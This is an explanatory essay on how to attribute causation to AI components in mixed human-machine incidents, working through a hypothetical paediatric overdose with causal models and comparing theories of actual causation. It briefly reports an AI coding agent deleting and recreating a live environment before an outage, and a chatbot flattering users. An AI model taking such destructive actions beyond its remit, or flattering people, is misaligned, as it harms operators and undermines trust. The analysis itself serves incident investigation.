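# Assigning causal responsibility to AI components in mixed human-machine incidents

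## What does it mean to say that an AI system caused an incident?

Causal attribution is the part of an accident investigation that identifies which events and conditions caused the harm. When an AI system was involved, the candidate causes usually include the AI's output, what people did with it, the software that put it into effect, and the circumstances at the time. Several parties want the answer for different reasons. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a design for auditing groups of AI agents and robots, lists an operator who must choose a repair, an insurer who must price the loss, a regulator who wants an explanation, and a vendor whose product is under suspicion.

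In a hypothetical incident, a hospital uses an AI model to draft prescriptions. A clinician admits a two-year-old who weighs 12 kilograms but enters the weight as 120. The correct dose of the drug is 10 milligrams per kilogram. The model does not flag the weight, though no two-year-old weighs that much, and drafts a dose of 1,200 milligrams instead of 120. A pharmacist approves the draft without checking it. The pharmacy software has an alarm for doses over the safe limit, but someone has switched it off, and the child receives ten times the correct dose.

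Whether the AI caused this overdose has a definite answer, once it is clear what "caused" means and what "the AI" takes in.

### General and actual causation

Philosophers distinguish general (or type) causation from actual (or token, or singular) causation. "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is a general causal claim about driving, while "the drought caused the famine" is a claim of actual causation about one drought and one famine. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022).

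"This model tends to accept implausible weights" is a general claim, which a tester can establish by feeding the model a thousand faulty records and counting how many it accepts. "This draft led to this child's overdose" is a claim of actual causation, which such counting can't establish. A model that misses only one bad weight in a million may have missed this one, while a model that misses half of them may have had no part in an overdose that a nurse measured out by hand. Judgments about a particular harm require actual causation, which *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) treats as underlying both legal responsibility and moral blame.

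### The overdose as a set of equations

The usual tool for studying actual causation is the structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that give each variable's value in terms of the others. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) traces such equations to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s and credits their present form to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the framework now dominates discussion of both actual and general causation.

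The overdose needs six variables. Each has the value 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not.

- W: the clinician enters a wrong weight.
- V: the AI model fails to query an implausible weight.
- M: the AI model drafts an overdose.
- P: the pharmacist approves without checking.
- L: the dose-limit alarm is off.
- Y: the patient receives an overdose.

Two equations connect them:

M = W and V

Y = M and P and L

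Halpern (2018) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that an equation of this kind works like an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the reverse. The values of W, V, P and L come from factors outside the equations, such as a tired clinician, the AI model's training, a busy pharmacy and a settings menu.

An intervention sets one variable to a value from outside and leaves the other equations as they are. Suppose a colleague deletes the draft before the pharmacist sees it. This sets M to 0, so Y becomes 0. W stays at 1, because deleting the draft does not change what the clinician typed an hour earlier. Halpern and Hitchcock make the same point with a barometer. Low air pressure causes a low reading, but pushing the needle up does not raise the air pressure.

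Under the but-for test, X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. Halpern finds the idea in David Hume's writing from 1748 and thinks it may be the test courts use most to decide who caused an injury. To apply it here, we intervene to set each factor to 0 in turn and solve the equations again.

| Intervention | M (draft overdose) | Y (patient overdosed) |
|---|---|---|
| None: events as they happened | 1 | 1 |
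| W = 0: the clinician enters the right weight | 0 | 0 |
| V = 0: the AI model queries the weight | 0 | 0 |
| P = 0: the pharmacist checks | 1 | 0 |
| L = 0: the alarm is on | 1 | 0 |

W, V, P and L all pass the but-for test. So does M, the draft itself, through which W and V affect the outcome. An outcome can have four causes. In Halpern's example, a forest is so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match, so the lightning and the match are each a cause of the fire. The but-for test gives wrong answers when another sufficient cause was also operating (overdetermination) or would have taken over (preemption), but neither was the case in this overdose.

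The equations state general facts, which do not by themselves determine actual causation. Suppose the same mistakes recur a week later with the alarm on. Both equations still hold, and the AI model is just as prone to miss a bad weight. But L is now 0, so the alarm stops the dose and there is no overdose for V to have caused.

Many AI models generate their output partly at random, which complicates the analysis. Had the clinician typed 12, the model would very probably, but perhaps not certainly, have drafted a safe dose. For such cases, the philosopher David Lewis proposed asking whether the outcome would have been much less likely without the suspected cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Halpern prefers to keep the equations deterministic and put the uncertainty in the background factors, which for a language model would include the random draw.

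### Two true answers and no repair

So "the AI caused it" and "a human caused it" are both true, but the hospital can't work out what to fix from either statement. Any of four repairs would have saved this child: a weight field that rejects 120 for a two-year-old, an AI model that flags the number, a pharmacist with time to check, or a working alarm. To choose among them, the hospital needs general facts, such as how often each fault occurs and what else each repair would catch. For example, a working alarm would also stop overdoses that no AI had drafted, while a better AI model would not.

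Amazon and the *Financial Times* had a public argument of this sort in February 2026. According to the newspaper, as relayed in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had assigned Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make some changes the previous December. (An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by using software tools.) Kiro reportedly determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed. Amazon replied that the interruption, which it said affected a single service in one of 39 regions, was the result of "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

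If the newspaper reported the events correctly, the outage required both the agent's deletion and the engineer's over-broad permissions, so "user error" does not imply "not AI". Amazon's stronger argument is that the same misconfiguration could have let any tool, or a person, do the same damage. That is a good reason to fix the permissions, and the company did add mandatory peer review for access to live systems. But the fact that another tool or person could have done the same damage does not show that the agent's choice made no difference in December.

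### What counts as part of the AI

V is a fact about "the AI model", but that phrase is loose. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, read more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found no clear, consistent distinction between an AI model and an AI system. They propose that a model consists of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to run them, and that a system consists of one or more models together with an interface, the configuration and any other components.

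Under that division, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come with every use of the product) is outside the model. So are the database where the system looks up documents and the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is. Filters that screen inputs or outputs are a borderline case, since some have trained weights of their own. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

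Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, take a broader view of what can contribute to an incident, which is probably right for an investigator. Their list includes the training data and learning methods, the scaffolding (code that assembles the model's inputs and passes its outputs on), the tools, the information the agent received and the way the user defined the task. Most of these factors result from a choice by the developer who built the AI or the deployer who put it to use. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its context can blur, and they advise classifying a factor in whichever way best helps identify a fix.

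An AI system's odd behaviour looks much the same from outside whichever component is at fault. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because its system prompt had been changed. A month earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4o had begun to flatter users, and training was the suspected cause. OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial by itself, might together have caused the behaviour.

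A case from spring 2026 shows that the fault can lie outside the model's weights. Users of Claude Code, a coding tool, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for more than an hour, and a new line in the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. The API, which other companies' software uses to reach the same models, had none of these problems. The users were right that "the AI" had got worse, but retraining the model would have been the wrong fix.

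### How the choice of variables shapes the answer

The equations can be just as loose. A manager might model the overdose with a single variable, "the medication system failed", and set Y equal to it. The but-for test would then give a true result, that the system caused the overdose, but the result would be useless because the variable combines the clinician, the AI model, the pharmacist and the alarm.

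Leaving out a single variable does damage that is harder to notice. Without L, the second equation becomes Y = M and P, and the disabled alarm cannot count as a cause of anything. Halpern gives the example of a man with lung cancer. If the causal model has no variable for smoking, nobody can use it to conclude that smoking caused the disease. A hospital that did not want to discuss its alarm settings could likewise leave them out of its model and still reason validly from it.

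Adding a variable can also shift the fault. Suppose the hospital's system prompt forbids the AI model from asking clinicians questions, and that without this instruction the model would have queried the weight. Call the instruction S and write V = S. S then also passes the but-for test, so the AI model's apparent failing is also an effect of the deployer's decision. A vendor would therefore want S included in the equations, while the hospital might want it left out.

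Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective. Asked what caused a car crash, a traffic engineer might name the road design, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. All four answers are reasonable, and a suitable choice of variables will yield any of them. But once someone has chosen the variables, facts about the world determine the equations. One can in principle check, for example, whether a query from the AI model would have prevented the overdose. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) repeats the warning that building a good causal model is "more of an art than a science". Halpern sees an advantage in moving the dispute to which causal model describes the world better, since lawyers argue about that anyway.

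Writing the variables down is more reliable than judging causation by intuition. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) asked people to judge chains of events in which an AI and a human both contributed to harm. When the two roles were swapped, participants still rated the human as more of a cause, even where both had performed the same action, whereas the but-for test gives the same result whoever fills the roles. Adding the AI's developer to the chain lowered the ratings of the human user but not those of the AI. When the AI was split into a language model and an agentic component, participants rated the agentic component as more of a cause.

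### Cause, blame and liability

Saying that an AI system caused an incident does not by itself blame anyone. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses of "responsible": being a cause of the event, having a role with duties attached, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. Something is responsible in the causal sense if it is a cause of the event, even if it is not the only or the most important one. On their account, an AI system can be responsible in this sense but cannot be liable or blameworthy. No legal system recognises an AI system as a person, and they argue that it cannot choose to act otherwise, which is a philosophical position rather than a finding. An inquiry into liability must therefore examine the people and institutions behind the AI system.

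Cause and blame are distinct, and either can exist without the other. Halpern describes a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets while the rest have blanks, and none of them knows which. Only one marksman causes the prisoner's death, yet all ten carry the same blame. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient is a cause of the death, but may not be to blame if the doctor could not have known about the side effect. Du and Chen report duty, breach, causation and harm as separate findings, so an auditor can state that someone violated an obligation and that the violation changed nothing. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) points out that even someone who contributed nothing can be liable, as when the law makes an employer answer for an employee's wrong.

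The law may also single out one of many causes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues refer to well-documented engineering failures, but only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, bore criminal liability. NHS England is so concerned that naming a cause will lead to blame that it advises patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause" at all. Porter and colleagues think this concern is excessive, provided investigators remember that causing a harm is only one condition for being to blame for it.

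The label "AI incident" does not assign fault either. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development applies it when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain kinds of harm. The overdose qualifies even if the hospital decides that the pharmacist deserves all the blame.

An investigator at the hospital has four questions to answer:

1. Which factors were causes of the overdose?
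2. How much did each of them matter?
3. What evidence shows it?
4. Who answers for it?

The two equations can settle which factors were causes only because the incident is invented and the equations are given as part of it. In a real hospital, someone would have to find out whether the alarm was off at the time, whether the pharmacist saw the same draft that the AI model wrote, and what the model would have done with a different prompt. The but-for test also doesn't show how much each factor mattered, since it gives the same result for W, V, P and L. Who is responsible for the overdose depends on what each person knew and what duty they had to the child, and the equations have no variables for these.

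## How can a cause be identified when the harm would have happened anyway?

The but-for test worked for the child's overdose because the overdose would not have happened if any one of its causes had been absent. The test fails when something else would have produced the same harm.

Suppose the hospital now lets the AI model send orders straight to the pharmacy. The model accepts a wrong weight and orders 1,200 milligrams for a child who should get 120. A clinician misplaces a decimal point and orders the same dose for the same child. Let M be 1 if the model places its order, C be 1 if the clinician places theirs, and Y be 1 if the child receives an overdose. The story can continue in two ways.

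In the **two-dose case**, the pharmacy fills both orders and the child receives both doses. Either dose alone is an overdose, so:

Y = M or C

Philosophers call this overdetermination: two causes occur, and each would have sufficed for the outcome.

In the **blocked-order case**, the model's order arrives first, and the pharmacy software rejects the clinician's order as a duplicate. The child receives only the dose that the model ordered. Let D be 1 if the pharmacy dispenses the clinician's order. Then:

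D = C and not M

Y = M or D

This is preemption: one cause produces the outcome and cuts off a backup that would otherwise have produced it.

| Intervention | Two-dose case: Y | Blocked-order case: D | Blocked-order case: Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: events as they happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M = 0: the model places no order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C = 0: the clinician places no order | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Y is 1 in every row, so neither order passes the but-for test in either case. But it is absurd to conclude that neither order caused the overdose. The result is worst in the blocked-order case, where only the model's order reached the child, yet the vendor can truthfully say that the child would have had an overdose anyway.

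The but-for test fails in this way only if the second cause was actually under way. According to the published accounts of the Amazon outage, nobody had started another process that would have caused it anyway, so the test still works there.

### Holding the facts fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the most influential repair in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. In the modified definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

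1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables W, and some alternative value x′, such that the outcome does not happen if X is set to x′ while every variable in W stays at the value it actually had.
3. X is minimal: no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

X can be one variable or several together. The variables in W, with their values, are the contingency. W may be empty, in which case the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause still counts as a cause.

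In the blocked-order case, the model's order meets all three conditions, so it is a cause. The first condition holds because M and Y were both 1. For the second, we put D in W, which keeps D at its actual value of 0, since the pharmacy did not dispense the clinician's order. If we then set M to 0, Y = M or D gives 0, and the child is safe. The third condition holds because M is a single variable.

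The clinician's order, C, does not qualify as a cause. If we set C to 0, the only other variables we can hold fixed are M, which was 1, and D, which was 0. With M at 1, the child receives an overdose whether or not we hold D fixed. Nor is C part of a larger cause. Setting both M and C to 0 prevents the overdose, but setting M alone to 0 also prevents it when D is held at 0, so the pair isn't minimal.

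The two-dose case has no D. Setting either M or C to 0 leaves the other at 1, so the overdose still happens and neither order is a cause by itself. Only setting both to 0 prevents the overdose, so the cause is the pair, and each order is part of a cause.

Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under this definition. He thinks it useful that the definition separates harms that needed both factors from harms that needed only one. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021), Halpern later suggested treating "part of a cause" as a synonym for "cause".

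Holding D at 0 can seem unjustified, since D would have been 1 if the model had placed no order. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) concedes that fixing variables at their actual values seems "somewhat ad hoc" at first, but argues that fixing those off a given path isolates a factor's effect along that path. The clinician's order never left the pharmacy, so the definition tests the effect of the model's order with that fact held fixed. A hospital choosing repairs should also ask the separate question of whether the child would have been safe without the model.

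### Why the earlier versions changed

The original definition also let the investigator hold variables at values they never had. In the two-dose case, the investigator can set C to 0, which makes Y depend on M. The model's order is therefore a cause in its own right, and so is the clinician's, by the same argument.

Without a limit on this freedom, one could set M to 0 in the blocked-order case, find that Y now depends on C, and wrongly count the clinician's order as a cause. The original definition therefore also requires that, with the suspected cause at its actual value and the contingency in place, the outcome still occurs even if other variables return to their actual values. The clinician's order fails this requirement because if D returns to 0 while M is 0 and C is 1, there is no overdose.

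The guard turned out to be too weak. In a counterexample that Halpern takes from Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires another gun. In fact, A loads the first gun but B never fires it, and C kills the prisoner. The original definition makes A's loading a cause of the death, because it lets us imagine that B shot and C didn't. The 2005 update blocks this by requiring that the outcome still occur when only some of these imagined changes are made.

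The updated definition also gives odd results. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. If a third candidate enters and gets no votes, the two people who voted for B become causes of A's victory, because one can imagine eight of A's supporters defecting to the newcomer. The modified definition rules out such imagined defections unless the defectors are themselves part of the suspected cause. It is also the strictest of the three definitions, because Halpern proves that anything it counts as part of a cause is a cause under both older versions.

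### The variable that separates the two cases

If an investigator leaves D out of the blocked-order case, the equation becomes Y = M or C, the same as in the two-dose case, and the definition treats the two orders alike. Halpern concludes that any model of preemption must contain a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the actual cause. If two people fired at a victim, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered. In the pharmacy case, it is whether the clinician's order was dispensed.

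Rewriting the equation can also mislead. "M or (C and not M)" is logically equivalent to "M or C", so in the two-dose case the clinician's lawyer could invent a variable K = C and not M, rewrite the equation as Y = M or K, and hold K at its actual value of 0. Under the modified definition, the model's order would then be the only cause. The vendor's lawyer could do the same with M and C swapped.

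Halpern illustrates this manoeuvre with a forest fire and calls the result a feature, because adding such a variable shows which mechanism the modeller cares about. This defence is weak when the modeller is a party to the dispute. A better safeguard is to require that each variable stand for an event that could have gone differently while the others stayed as they were. D meets this requirement, since a pharmacy can fail to dispense an order for many reasons. K doesn't, because "the clinician ordered and the model didn't" can't be false when the clinician orders and the model doesn't.

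### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Legal scholars addressed this problem before computer scientists did. Richard Wright developed the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") from 1985, building on H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the outcome, and if the set would not have been sufficient without it.

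In the two-dose case, the model's order is sufficient for the harm by itself, so it is the only member of its sufficient set, and removing it leaves the set empty. The order is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the clinician's. Neither verdict depends on what would have happened otherwise, which is why Wright regards the test as an alternative to counterfactual theories.

In the blocked-order case, the result of the test depends on what "sufficient" means. The clinician's order guarantees an overdose, because the child gets the model's dose if the model also orders and the clinician's dose if it doesn't. If sufficiency is purely logical, the blocked order is a necessary element of a sufficient set, and the test wrongly counts it as a cause. As Beckers (2020) explains in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Wright replies that sufficiency must be causal. Every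 step from the condition to the outcome must instantiate a causal law, and all the conditions of that law must actually have been met. The clinician's order fails this requirement because it could reach the child only if the pharmacy dispensed it, which never happened.

Halpern complains that definitions in ordinary English leave readers to guess what a "sufficient condition" is. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) tried to make the test precise with a version inspired by NESS, and gave conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition. Beckers rejects that version because it can miss a but-for cause. For example, if a trainee assassin loses his nerve and his supervisor shoots the victim instead, Halpern's version does not count the supervisor's shot as a cause of the death.

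Beckers's own formalisation uses chains in which each link is a necessary element of a set sufficient for the next. Under this chain rule, the first link is a cause of the last. The rule handles both medication cases but goes wrong in a third, where the model places no order and the software therefore lets the clinician's order through. The pharmacy could dispense the clinician's order only because the model placed none, and the dispensing led to the overdose. By the chain rule, the AI model's *not* ordering an overdose caused the overdose. Beckers calls the matching result in a standard example unacceptable and adds a counterfactual condition that the alternative to a cause must not bring about the same outcome along the same chain or a shortened version of it. If the model had ordered, its order would have caused the overdose directly, which is a shortened version of the chain through the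 pharmacy, so its failure to order is not a cause.

His 2021 paper shows that the legal and the counterfactual traditions are closer than Wright supposed. Beckers distinguishes three strengths of sufficiency:

- **Weak:** if we set the cause and leave everything else alone, the outcome follows.
- **Direct:** the outcome follows whatever values all the other variables take.
- **Strong:** a chain of directly sufficient steps leads from the cause to the outcome.

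Each of the three kinds of sufficiency can apply in all circumstances or only in the actual ones, and "necessary" has two readings, which gives twelve definitions of a cause. One of them, built on weak sufficiency in the actual circumstances, is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition. The two older Halpern–Pearl definitions match none of the twelve.

Beckers prefers a definition built on strong sufficiency. The clinician's blocked order is weakly sufficient for the overdose in all circumstances, but not strongly sufficient, because whether the pharmacy dispenses the dose depends on what the model does. In the two-dose case, each order is strongly sufficient, so each is a cause in its own right under his definition.

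### Following the process

Another school of thought looks for a process connecting the cause to the harm. The philosopher Ned Hall has argued that "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, which the but-for test detects. The other is production, in which one event brings about another through a continuous series of intermediate events. The model's order produced the overdose, since the series runs from the order to the pharmacy's shelf to the syringe. The clinician's order stops at the duplicate check. On this view, investigators need not ask what would have happened otherwise, and the backup is irrelevant because no process connects it to the child. The drawback is that harm can depend on an event without any process connecting the two, as when an alarm is switched off and nothing travels from it to the patient.

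*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) defines causes within a time-ordered record of actions. In the simplest version, the primary cause is the action that turned the outcome from false to true, provided no later action turned it back. Earlier actions are indirect causes if they made the primary cause possible or effective.

In the blocked-order case, this theory makes the nurse's injection the primary cause and the model's order an indirect one. In the two-dose case, it is the only theory that counts just the order behind the first injection, because that injection makes "the child received an overdose" true and the second changes nothing. If the outcome is instead described as "the child received more than 2,000 milligrams", the second injection becomes the primary cause and the first an indirect one. Investigators should therefore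 settle on a description of the harm before tracing a log this way.

Tracing can also count too many events as causes. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a power plant's cooling system fails, engineers repair it, and it fails again. Tracing identifies the second failure as the primary cause of the system being down, but it also counts the repair as an indirect cause, because the system could not have failed again without being repaired. For the primary cause, the choice between tracing and counterfactuals matters less than it seems. Khan and colleagues prove that the traced primary cause is exactly the one that passes an amended but-for test, in which the outcome no longer follows if the cause and the actions it preempted are both removed.

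| Theory | Two-dose case | Blocked-order case |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither order | Neither order |
| Original Halpern–Pearl | Each order | The model's order |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | The pair; each order is part of a cause | The model's order |
| NESS, with causal sufficiency | Each order | The model's order |
| Strong sufficiency (Beckers) | Each order | The model's order |
| Tracing a time-ordered record | The order behind the first dose | The model's order |

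In the case of the blocked order, every theory except the but-for test counts the model's order as a cause, even though the clinician would have done the same thing anyway. The theories disagree about the two doses, though much of the disagreement is about whether to say "cause" or "part of a cause". *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which applies the theory of actual causality to machines that combine software with physical parts, calls each of two arsonists an actual cause of a fire that either could have started alone.

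### Same equations, different verdicts

A harder problem arises when two cases have the same equations but seem to require different causal judgments. In an example that Halpern takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, which has the same form as Y = M or C. Yet few people would say that the antidote caused the survival. A definition based only on the equations must treat the antidote and the clinician's overdose the same way.

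The blocked-order case has an awkward twin of this kind. Suppose a routing program sends an order for an overdose to pharmacy A instead of pharmacy B, and either would have filled it. Let R be 1 if the program chooses A. Then:

A = R

B = not R

Y = A or B

If B is held at its actual value of 0 and R is set to 0, nobody fills the order. Under the modified definition, the choice of pharmacy therefore caused the overdose. That seems wrong, since the program only selected the route. But the blocked-order case has the same pattern, because with the clinician's order in place it reduces to D = not M and Y = M or D. Halpern discusses the original version of this puzzle, Hall's story of an engineer who switches a train between two tracks that later rejoin. The switch is a cause of the train's arrival if the modeller uses a separate variable for each track, but not if a single variable represents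 which track the train took.

Halpern's remedy adds information about what is normal. The modeller ranks possible situations by how normal they are, and a contingency counts only if the situation it creates is at least as normal as what actually happened. A train that vanishes from the left-hand track after the engineer sends it there is less normal than a train that arrives, so the switch no longer counts as a cause. A world with poison and no antidote is not at least as normal as the actual one, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause either.

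Halpern admits that in some cases no version of the definition gives the intuitive answer without this help. In a hospital equivalent, a tester sends a fake overdose order only because the dose alarm is on, and the alarm stops it. If the fake order is held fixed and the alarm is switched off, a patient is harmed, so the alarm counts as a cause of that patient's safety. But the tester would not have sent the order if the alarm had been off, and there was no other threat to the patient.

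What counts as normal can depend on statistics, moral rules, conventions or legal standards. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash. If the belt fell short of the legal standard, it may count as a cause of the death. If it met the standard and broke under extreme force, people blame the circumstances.

Halpern raises the objection that the ranking gives the modeller too much power, since anyone can defeat a causal claim by ranking the necessary contingencies as abnormal. In the blocked-order case, the model's order was identified as a cause using a contingency in which the clinician's order went unfilled although no other order blocked it. A vendor could call that contingency abnormal, and the model's order would no longer count as a cause. Halpern answers that psychological research limits which rankings are reasonable. That may restrain an honest modeller,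 but an adversary could still defeat the claim with a single arguable ranking. An investigator who appeals to normality should therefore publish the verdict both with and without the ranking.

Other writers reject the evidence behind the objection. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) criticises rejecting a definition because it gives an unintuitive verdict on one of a few favourite examples, which include preemption and the switch. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that a universal mathematical definition of actual causality has been hard to find, and that some authors now argue for several. Halpern does not claim to have found the right definition either, and says that the most one can hope to show is that a definition is useful. By that standard, agreement between theories is better evidence than success on any single puzzle, and the theories agree on preemption.

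### Unequal doses

Contributions to a real harm often differ in size. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes two poisoners, each of whom could have given any amount. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. Under both the modified definition and the NESS test, Julie is a cause of his death and Jane is not even part of a cause, because Julie's dose was enough without hers. The result is the same even if Jane gives 99% of a lethal dose.

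Dyrkolbotn then supposes that Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose. Changing Julie's action alone no longer saves Bob, because two half doses still kill him. Saving him requires changing Jane's action too, so Jane becomes part of the cause. Jane's causal status therefore depends on an option that Julie did not use, and it is unclear why it should.

Jane is a cause in the original story under the older Halpern–Pearl definitions, but those definitions don't resolve the difficulty. In Halpern's pollution example, company A dumps 100 kilograms into a river and company B dumps 60, when 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. Only A is a cause under the modified definition. Under the older ones, whether B is a cause depends on whether A could have dumped some intermediate amount, or only 100 kilograms or nothing. Halpern remarks that lawyers would typically want to treat B as a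 contributor, and he would handle the case with degrees of responsibility and blame.

Dyrkolbotn prefers to read "cause" as "causal contribution" and to adopt what he calls the principle of presumption, under which a possible cause counts as preempted only if independent evidence shows that it was. This seems the better rule for an investigator. The pharmacy's records can show that the software blocked the clinician's order, whereas nothing blocked Jane's poison, which was in Bob's body when he died.

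### When the equations involve chance

So far every equation has had one definite result, but an AI model's output is partly random. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) lets an equation return a set of possible values and builds a new definition of actual causation from this. The definition starts from a simplified model, made by deleting an arrow between two variables and replacing the lost influence with uncertainty. The simplified model must disconnect some earlier variable from a later one and still fit what happened. X is an actual cause of Y if, in some such model, Y might have been different had X been different.

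In the blocked-order case, we can delete the arrow from D to Y. Under the resulting equation for Y, the child receives an overdose if the model orders one, and otherwise may or may not. The child might therefore have been safe without the model's order, so that order is a cause. The clinician's order is not a cause, because deleting the arrow cuts its only route to the child. In the two-dose case, we can delete either order's arrow, so each order is a cause.

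Beckers argues that the purpose of claims about actual causes is to help people test and communicate which causal model is true. He derives the definition from that purpose rather than defending it by the verdicts it gives. The drawback is that "might have been different" is very easy to satisfy. A one-in-a-million chance that the child would have been safe satisfies it as well as a near certainty, and Beckers leaves a probabilistic version to later work.

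*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities, and gives the example of a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and refused her anyway. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have refused her without checking it. So neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But Alice did not fail a credit check, and if we hold that fixed, a man would have received the loan, so her gender was the cause rather than her credit.

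Halpern's definition requires at least one contingency in which the harm depends on the factor. Probabilistic causal impact, a method from Urbaniak and colleagues, samples many contingencies and averages the results into a graded score. On a synthetic model that included overdetermination and preemption, the scores agreed with actual causality in all ten checks. Urbaniak and colleagues also prove that, under stated conditions, a factor's score is positive exactly when it is an actual cause in Halpern's sense.

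Sampling can miss a dependence that appears only in a rare contingency. The method also needs an existing causal model that can simulate what would have happened otherwise, and a hospital with only an order log does not have one.

### The cost of checking

Finding actual causes can take a lot of computation. With 20 other variables, there are about a million sets that one might hold fixed. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed contingency, but no known general method avoids a search that can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The original definition puts the problem in a class that computer scientists believe is harder still, because each contingency requires further checks of its own.

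Earlier exact algorithms either returned a single smallest cause or could not guarantee a complete list. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, by Woydt and colleagues, presents the first algorithm proved to find all actual causes under the modified definition, and only those. The algorithm works backwards from the outcomes in which the harm does not occur, computing which combinations of earlier values are compatible with them. Testing a suspected cause then only requires looking up whether the facts held fixed appear in one of those combinations. In experiments on randomly generated models with two-valued variables, this was practical for up to 15 variables, though the worst case remains exponential.

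Fifteen variables are more than enough for the pharmacy case, but a long AI agent run has far more steps than that, so somebody has to choose which ones to include in the causal model. The vendor also has more to compute than the clinician's side. The clinician's side can show that the AI model's order was a cause by producing one contingency, such as D held at 0, which anyone can check in moments, while the vendor has to rule out every contingency to show that the order was not a cause.

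## What should the AI's behaviour be compared with?

The but-for test compares what happened with an alternative. In the child's overdose, the alternative was easy to pick because the AI model either queried the implausible weight or didn't. Real investigators have more alternatives to choose from, and people who say the child would have been safe "without the AI" could mean several things.

Suppose three more things are true of the original incident, in which the clinician typed 120 kilograms instead of 12. Before the hospital bought the AI, it used a calculator that multiplied the recorded weight by 10. The previous version of the model also accepted implausible weights. A competent prescriber who saw "age 2, 120 kg" would have asked someone to weigh the child again.

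| Comparison | What happens instead | Overdose? |
|---|---|---|
| No draft at all | Nobody orders the drug | No, but the child goes untreated |
| The old calculator | It multiplies 120 by 10 | Yes |
| The correct output | The model queries the weight | No |
| A competent human in the same role | The prescriber queries the weight | No |
| The earlier model version | It also drafts 1,200 milligrams | Yes |
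| The same model with the alarm on | The alarm stops the 1,200 milligrams | No |

The facts of the incident are the same in every row, but the AI makes a difference only in some. In the last row, the draft doesn't change, so that comparison tests the alarm setting rather than the model.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines causation by contrast: X = x *rather than* x′ caused one outcome rather than another. This wording stops the rows from contradicting each other. Accepting the weight rather than querying it caused an overdose rather than a safe dose, but using the AI rather than the calculator did not. A vendor who says only that "the AI made no difference" has left out what the AI is being compared with.

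The calculator, unlike the clinician's blocked order, was not a backup already under way. Comparing the AI with the calculator helps decide whether the hospital should have bought the AI, but the draft is still a cause of this overdose. Similarly, comparing the AI with its earlier version helps decide whether to undo an update.

Even "the correct output" needs careful definition. If the clinician had typed 14 instead of 12, the right dose for the child would still be 120 milligrams, but neither the model nor a competent prescriber could have known that from the record. An investigator who compared the model's draft with the ideal dose would then find a difference that a better model could not have removed.

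### Harm measured against a default

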